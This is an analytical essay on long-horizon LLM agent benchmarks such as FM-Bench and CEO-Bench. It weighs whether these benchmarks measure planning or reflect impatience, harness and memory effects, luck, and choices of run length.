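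With only 15 models, these correlations are fairly uncertain. If a behaviour had no relation to the score, chance would still produce a correlation as strong as −0.58 about 2% of the time, −0.50 about 6% of the time, and 0.45 about 9% of the time. Wang and colleagues also dropped three other measures because their relation to the score changed direction between seeds, and trying more measures makes it more likely that some will correlate with the score by chance. The correlations also don't establish cause. A model that understands the game better probably does all three things and also picks better teams, so cutting late investment may not itself raise a score by much.

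### The 2,100M that Opus didn't spend

Wang and colleagues ran the same models and the scripted baseline in one shared league, the Arena. In year 10, Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19, it wrote that the score discounted its reserves and that it should turn them into young players. It finished with about 2,100M unspent and came 12th out of 16.

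The money could have made a large difference. Opus finished with only 40 points for league results, and a title is worth 100. Under the scoring formula, one title would have raised its score from 28 to about 38.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Opus "wrote the right long-range plan and did not execute it". This fits the notes, but a note about spending idle cash is closer to a goal than a plan. To act on it, Opus had to choose players, work out what they were worth, bid enough to get them and agree on wages the club could afford. If Opus never chose any players, it stopped planning too early, but if it chose them and then forgot to bid, it failed at execution in the sense Sinha and colleagues use.

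It may also have tried to buy players and failed. In the solo games, the typical model made 30 offers for each player it signed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73, while the oracle needed one. A rejected bid raises the seller's hidden asking price, so a manager who starts low can push the price up with each attempt. A club run this way would pile up cash even if its manager was eager to invest, because the manager would lack skill at pricing bids.

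Caution may also explain the unspent cash. Opus was fired or went insolvent once during the Arena run, which would justify some reserve, though hardly 2,100M. It also held a lot of idle cash in its solo games, so the Arena result wasn't entirely due to chance. The logs record every bid, so they can be checked for serious offers between years 10 and 20. If Opus made many, poor pricing is the more likely explanation, and if it made few, the problem came earlier, when Opus had to turn the goal into steps.

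### Sensible turns that don't add up

In SidConArena, Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose individual turns seem reasonable. It saves resources, keeps a balanced stock and never attempts an impossible action. But it doesn't buy productive assets early, so it misses the growth they would have brought and reaches the last turns with little capacity to convert resources into points.

This is close to what people usually mean by short-sighted play. But Feng and colleagues chose this one game to illustrate a pattern, and they don't report how many games went the same way. Most of the models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were no longer among the strongest by mid-2026.

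The harness may have contributed. At the start of each turn, a separate call to the model writes a long-term plan from the current state of the game, and other calls then handle trading, production and bidding. If each new plan starts from scratch, the agent could drop a good investment strategy halfway through without deciding against it.

An agent that misjudges prices could show the same pattern. If it overvalues ships, the auction currency, it will be reluctant to spend them on new assets even if it is willing to wait for a return. Weak bargaining makes this worse. In another example, an agent held a scarce token that several players wanted but accepted the first offer, which left it with less to invest.

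### Are the models impatient?

Some researchers have tested patience separately, with tasks that require almost no planning. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim a reward of 1 and end the game, or wait. If it waited through every step, it got 2.

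The experiment was run 84,540 times on eight mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The models waited until the end in about 82% of runs. About a third of the early claims came at the first opportunity.

Much of the impatience came from the prompts. In many runs, the model had instructions to play a child, an older person or someone who craves sweets. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. Without the age and craving instructions, nearly all runs ended with the larger reward. A model that claims early while playing a greedy child is following its instructions, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would run a business.

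*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) found the same thing with a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model waited in 76% of 19,200 runs, and in nearly all runs once the age and craving instructions were removed. In both experiments, requiring the model to question itself before each choice made it slightly more likely to give in.

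These tests are easy. The prompt states both rewards, waiting carries no penalty, and the right action is the same at every step. A model can pass them and still not know whether to build an academy or buy a striker. But if models were inherently very impatient, these tests should have shown it, and without the role-playing they mostly didn't.

Questionnaires about money also suggest patience, though less reliably. In a common model of human choice, an amount $A$ that arrives after $D$ days has a present value of

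$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report a $k$ of about 0.013 for people and less than 0.005 for language models. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a person and at least $67 to a model.

However, the models' preferences were unstable. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. A consistent chooser waits more often when the extra payment is larger or the delay is shorter, but most of the models' choices did not follow this pattern. Those models may not have a stable preference that a single discount rate could describe.

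A model may also answer as it thinks a person would. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user asks a model how it reached its answer to such a question. The model replies that it has no use for money and estimated the switching point from typical human impatience. Models' explanations of their own answers aren't always accurate, but this one is a good reason not to treat a discount rate from a questionnaire as a prediction of how an agent will invest.

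Another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues comes closer to testing planning, because waiting for the larger reward is sometimes wrong. They offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also said the result would be judged after one to five years, when only the $20,000 could have arrived. A model that always waits for the larger sum fails on these prompts, as would an agent in the workshop that bought machine B in a 50-day game.

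Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the $20,000 in 95% to 100% of these cases. The smaller Claude models did too, but they used a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the impossible option about half the time, mostly depending on which option came first. The stronger models can evidently match a payoff to a deadline when the prompt gives both. A business simulation is harder because the agent has to find out what an investment returns and fit it in with its other purchases.

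### People also invest badly when effects are delayed

Patient, well-informed people can make large mistakes of this kind. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) asked 49 people, including students, economists and company presidents, to manage the part of a simulated economy that makes industrial equipment. Their only decision in each of 36 periods was how much new equipment to order for their own factories.

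Equipment takes time to arrive, and a tenth of it wears out each period. The factories make their own equipment, so ordering more capacity adds to the demand they have to meet. Early in the game, orders from other industries rose from 450 to 500 units and stayed there. The participants could see everything except future orders, and they had no time limit.

The score was the average gap between capacity and demand, so lower was better. The best possible score was 19. The participants averaged 591, or 432 without one extreme case, and the best participant scored 78. Only four returned the economy to balance before the end.

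Most participants ordered far too much. Excluding the extreme case, capacity peaked at an average of about 1,700 units, while the best strategy needed no more than 630. In a typical game, the participant saw a shortage, kept ordering while earlier orders were still on their way, and ended up with a huge surplus. They then stopped ordering for so long that a new shortage began.

Sterman fitted a simple rule to these decisions that explained 85% of the variation. People replaced worn-out equipment and ordered more to close the gap they could see, but many took too little account of what they had already ordered. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a paper on a related experiment, compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

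That experiment used the beer distribution game, in which players manage stock along a supply chain. Most players blamed changes in customer demand for swings that their own orders had caused. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players how demand would vary, and the swings still occurred. So people can misjudge the delayed effects of their own actions even when they know what customer demand to expect.

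Sterman's participants invested too much because they failed to work out the later effects of their earlier decisions, which is a failure of planning rather than of patience or willingness to invest. A benchmark that counts more investment as foresight would have given many of them high scores. An agent that keeps upgrading its stadium in year 19 may also be planning poorly.

### How far the charge holds

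The leading models of 2026 make investments that take years to pay off, so they are not short-sighted in the strict sense. Most of those tested in FM-Bench cut back on investing as the end of the episode approached, and Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench began with heavy spending. There is little evidence that impatience is the main problem, although the tests that isolate it mostly used weaker models.

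Some models are short-sighted in a milder way. They leave money idle after writing that they should spend it, start slow projects too late to benefit, or make reasonable choices each turn that never form a strategy. GPT-5 similarly neglected staff research in Mini Amusement Parks. But models differ widely, and the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Gemini 3 Flash kept the least idle cash of any model in FM-Bench, yet it was among the least likely to cut slow investment at the end.

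It is harder to say how much any of these agents should have invested. The FM-Bench oracle pays for its academy and training ground early, but it also has advance information about which young players will turn out well. An agent without that information may be right to invest less. A better reference would be a strong planner with only the information the agents have. Researchers could then compare its spending with the agents' spending year by year.

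Wang and colleagues suggest giving agents a plan partway through a run, but leave this for future work. Opus 4.8 would be a good agent to test. Researchers could restart its Arena game from year 10 with no help, with a list of players to buy, and with both the list and the prices sellers would accept. If Opus spent its cash when given only the list, its problem would be turning its goal into steps. If it also needed the prices, its main problem would be pricing. If it kept the cash even with both, the problem would be execution or excessive caution.

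Current models could also play Sterman's investment game, which needs only 36 decisions and has a known best answer. Researchers would have to change the story and the numbers, because the models have probably read about the original. The game gives the player nearly all the relevant information, so a model that did well there but invested badly in FM-Bench would probably have trouble finding out what its investments return. A model that ordered far too much, as most people did, would have trouble reasoning about delays even when it has the information it needs.

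## Do long runs rank agents by planning, or by memory, tools and chance?

Designers often justify the expense of long runs by pointing out that a shorter run would have ranked the agents differently. Wang and colleagues make this case for FM-Bench, the 20-year football game. On one of their three seeds, the correlation between the interim and final rankings of the 15 models was only 0.19 after five years, rising to 0.78 after 15 years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. Claude Fable 5, the eventual winner, was fifth after five years.

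### A different order after more years

The models were so close early on that small events could change their ranking. After five years, ten of the 15 were within five points of each other, and one more league title would have put any of those ten in first place.

The agents also knew they were playing for 20 years, so their positions at year five don't show how they would have done in a five-year game. A good planner might accept a low position early to pay for players who mature later. In the workshop, the planner has no cash on day 35 because it has just bought machine B, while the greedy agent has 650. We would therefore expect a low correlation at year five if either planning or luck matters.

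Comparing seeds helps to tell these apart. Wang and colleagues published each model's average over three seeds and its scores on the first, so we can calculate its average on the other two. The table shows how well the rankings on the first seed match the final rankings on that seed and on the other two.

| Ranking on the first seed after | Correlation with final ranking, same seed | Correlation with final ranking, other two seeds |
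|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 10 years | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 15 years | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 20 years | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The ten-year ranking predicted results on the other seeds best, and the five-year ranking did almost as well as the full 20-year one. With only 15 models, these differences could be chance, but there is no sign that the second decade made the ranking a better predictor of how the models play in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fall also seems partly specific to the first seed, since the model tied for sixth on the other two.

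In FromPitch2Board, Zang tested four combinations of model and harness, each of which ran a club for three seasons, 32 times. DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came first in season one and last in season three. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, in Zang's own harness, rose from third to first. Its final lead of 6.2 points over V4 Pro in Claude Code is fairly secure (standard error 2.1). The gap between the two moved 9.0 points in V4 Flash's favor after season one, but that figure is less certain (standard error 3.7) and is the largest of the three such changes Zang reports. None of the four combinations kept any memory between decisions, so differences in memory can't explain the change in ranking.

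The three seasons are better evidence about greedy play than about how the agents rank. The score of Zang's greedy script fell from about 45 points in season one to 32 in season three, while the agents' scores rose from 56–61 points to 73–79. As in the workshop, a longer run made it much easier to tell the agents from the script.

V4 Pro in Claude Code also played ten seasons with two types of club. It averaged 85 points in season three, 47 in season six and 41 in season ten, slightly fewer than the greedy script. A three-season test would have ended at the peak. The decline began as players' contracts ran out. Agents in this game can't renew contracts or see when they end, so players leave. About seven left in season three, when the agent bought only one, and the squad shrank from 23 players at the end of season two to 12 by the end of season five.

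A planner who had worked out this rule would have bought replacements early, but an agent with no memory had little chance of noticing that players kept disappearing. The longer run exposed a real weakness. To find out whether it was in planning or memory, Zang would need to repeat the run with an agent that keeps notes.

Rankings can change with episode length even when there is nothing to plan. Suppose the workshop has no machines on sale. One agent loses 5% of its income throughout. Another loses nothing for the first 50 days, then loses 20% because it starts making mistakes as its history grows. The second agent leads by 800 to 775 after 50 days but trails by 1,200 to 1,250 after 100 days.

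Models can also rank differently across jobs of the same length. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models through a simulated year in each of three jobs: running a vending business, doing freelance work such as coding and financial questions, and attracting daily users to a content platform. GPT-5 Mini earned the most as a freelancer and the least from vending. The rank correlations between the jobs are all between −0.05 and 0.14. If long runs mainly measured one general ability to plan, the rankings should agree much more, although the team ran the freelance and platform tests only once per model.

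### The same model in a different harness

For CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal harness that clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. When they instead ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. They suspect that the coding agents' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, caused this. Sol's results vary so much that its worse result in Codex could be luck, but the drop in activity suggests that the harness had a real effect.

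In football, managers scored higher when Zang replaced the simple harness, which has no memory, with coding agents. The table shows the gains in standard deviations of the greedy script's points, with standard errors after the ±.

| New harness | Gain with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gain with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.40 ± 0.25 |
| Claude Code | 0.35 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.22 |
| Codex | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 0.38 ± 0.18 |

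Switching from Flash to Pro within the same harness changed the score by at most 0.09, but the two models come from the same family. Among all four models Zang tested in the simple harness, managers' scores differed by up to 0.68. The small difference between Flash and Pro therefore doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models in general.

Better memory doesn't seem to explain why the coding agents helped. Zang ran V4 Flash in Claude Code with and without a continuous session, in which the agent keeps its earlier context between decisions. Coaches scored the same either way. Managers earned 3.6 fewer points (standard error 2.3) with a continuous session, so it may have hurt them and almost certainly didn't help much. But these runs lasted only one season, and memory may matter more over ten.

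### Notebooks and memory systems

In FM-Bench, every decision point starts a new conversation, and the agent can pass its intentions on to later conversations only through a notebook. Wang and colleagues compared the wording of each model's notebook at the end of consecutive seasons, scoring similarity from 0 (a complete rewrite) to 1 (no change).

| Model | Similarity from season to season | Final rank of 15 |
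|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.23 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues describe two opposite failures in how agents kept notes. Sol only added to its notebook, which grew to about 200,000 characters, so the club's current state was hard to find among outdated entries. Sonnet and Qwen rewrote theirs so thoroughly that no plan lasted long enough to carry out. Fable kept a stable strategy in 3,000 to 6,000 characters and updated the details.

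The explanation is plausible, but the rankings support it only weakly. Sol finished fourth despite its supposed archive problem, and Haiku finished last even though its similarity was close to Fable's. Wang and colleagues also rated models' memory by how close each model's similarity was to 0.35, a value they chose because it worked best in the same data. Changing or removing the notebooks and comparing the scores could settle the matter, but they leave that experiment for future work.

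Hu and colleagues varied how much recent history Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro could see in the platform simulation, from 32 steps to 1,024. Pro did best with 128 steps and got worse with more. Flash improved at first, then declined, and recovered at 1,024. The agent takes one action a day in this year-long simulation. If each action counts as one step, any window longer than 365 steps holds the whole year, so differences between such windows are due to chance.

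Hu and colleagues also added four memory systems to the vending business. All four raised both models' average net worth, Flash's from $5,675 to between $7,360 and $10,099, and Pro's from $11,274 to between $13,679 and $18,939. Memory therefore probably helped. They also conclude that the best system depends on the model, because Flash did best with one and Pro with another. But without added memory, each model's results had a standard deviation of about $4,100 across five runs. If each system also had five runs with a similar spread, the gap between Flash's best and worst systems would be only about one standard error.

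The survey *The Horizon Gap* similarly concludes that separating the model's contribution from the harness's is the most consequential open measurement problem it found in the field. Chen, Wang and Qu say that no controlled comparison in the papers they collected answers it. Far more of those papers work on harnesses than on the basic agent loop, but this may only be because a harness is easier to change than a model. More elaborate ways of breaking up a task sometimes made agents worse, so better harnesses can't be the whole answer. Zang's later experiment is a small comparison of the kind they ask for, with two related models and one game.

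### How luck grows

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues used the same seed for GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million run and its two bankruptcies, so a harsher simulated market does not explain the failures. The runs probably diverged because a language model's output is partly random, and different early decisions led to different companies. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often Sol would survive. With one survival, the 95% confidence interval is 1% to 91%.

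Early luck can compound because a company with more cash can buy more research and advertising. Suppose luck typically moves a company's monthly growth up or down by 20 percentage points. If each month's luck is independent, it adds up to about 80 points ($20 \times \sqrt{16}$) over 16 months, which is about as long as a CEO-Bench run. A company with typical good luck then ends up about five times as large as an equally skilled one with typical bad luck.

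But skill also accumulates, and faster than luck does. If one agent's skill adds five points to growth every month, its advantage after 16 months is also 80 points. It would be ahead of the weaker agent 57% of the time after one month and 76% of the time after 16. Averaging 16 one-month runs for each agent would give the same 76%, so in this case one long run averages out luck as well as many short ones do.

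A longer run averages out luck only if each month's luck is independent and no company goes bankrupt. If an agent's result depends mostly on whether its company survives the first 200 days, the other 300 days do little to average out luck, and a 500-day run is closer to a single coin toss. Sol's results look more like this second case.

Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse. A model that makes $11 million a third of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt would earn less on average than one that always finishes with $4 million. But its best run would beat the steady model's 70% of the time with three runs each and 98% of the time with ten, so adding runs makes the ranking more misleading. Sol's three runs averaged $3.8 million, with a median of zero. Sol ranks above Qwen 3.7 Max, which never went bankrupt, by best run or by average, but below it by median.

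### What pairing can and can't remove

Comparing two agents on the same seeds removes the luck they share. If each agent's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between their scores on the same seeds is $r$, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

If paired results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them, as running twice as many games would. Pairing roughly halved the variance in Zang's test of changes during matches. With seasons paired by seed and club, the standard errors for the two DeepSeek models were 3.0 and 3.8 points. They would have been 4.4 and 5.3 if the seasons had been treated as unrelated.

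CEO-Bench and FromPitch2Board use separate random streams so that an agent's actions change fewer later random events. Wang and colleagues go further by calculating each random number from the type of event, the player or club involved, and the date. A player's injury roll on a given day is therefore the same no matter how many other rolls came before it.

Neither method removes the randomness in the model's own output. Zang ran V4 Flash in Claude Code twice on the same seeds, apparently with the same settings. It scored 1.02 as a manager the first time and 0.81 the second, a larger difference than the gain V4 Pro got from Claude Code.

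### Longer runs or more of them

Researchers with a fixed budget can afford fewer repeats if they make each run longer. The table shows what some runs cost. The CEO-Bench figures are for each model's best run, and the FromPitch2Board figure is converted from 22 yuan.

| Test and agent | Length | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 500 days | $348 | 2 |
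| CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 | 500 days | $265 | 3 |
| CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 days | $153 | 6 |
| FM-Bench, most expensive run | 20 seasons | $191 | 5 |
| FM-Bench, cheapest run | 20 seasons | $18 | 55 |
| FromPitch2Board, DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 10 seasons | about $3 | over 300 |

A typical model's FM-Bench scores have a standard deviation of about five points across seeds. If two such models have true scores five points apart, it takes about nine unpaired runs of each to separate them by two standard errors. Six of the 15 models have a standard deviation above ten points, and detecting the same gap between two of those would take more than 30 runs each. Wang and colleagues ran each model three times, which they say is too few to separate neighbouring models.

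If cost is proportional to length, two ten-year runs cost the same as one 20-year run. The comparison between seeds suggests the two runs would have ranked the models at least as well. But short runs alone would miss failures like the collapse in FromPitch2Board, which began only after three good seasons. A sensible compromise would be to rank agents on many shorter runs and use a few long ones to look for problems that take years to appear.

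### What would count as evidence of planning

Readers could judge a ranking much better if benchmarks reported every run's result, including bankruptcies, and not only the best. Repeating some seeds would also help, because the spread between runs on one seed shows how inconsistent the agent is, and any extra spread between seeds shows how much its result depends on the world it was given. Researchers should run each model in at least two harnesses, and once without its notes, to see what the harness contributes. To claim that length changes the ranking, they should run separate short games in which the agents know the end date, instead of using scores from partway through a long game.

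A change in ranking would be good evidence about planning if it appeared again on new seeds and in another harness, and if it shrank when there was nothing to invest in. The agents' early purchases should also predict which of them rise later.

There is weak evidence of this last pattern in FM-Bench. On the first seed, a model's final rank had almost no correlation with its club's net worth after ten years (0.05), but it had a correlation of 0.53 with the value of the club's squad at that point. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the richest then, with a net worth of 638M but only 111M in players, while Claude Fable 5 had a net worth of 470M and 218M in players. The players a club had bought therefore seem to have mattered more than its wealth. However, a valuable squad also reflects skill at judging players, and with 15 models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 4% of the time.

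The claim that long runs measure planning would be more convincing if they improved predictions about other tasks. Researchers could take models with similar scores on short runs and check whether those that do better over 20 years also do better in an unrelated task with slow payoffs, such as Sterman's investment game. If they don't, the extra years probably measure luck or something specific to football management.
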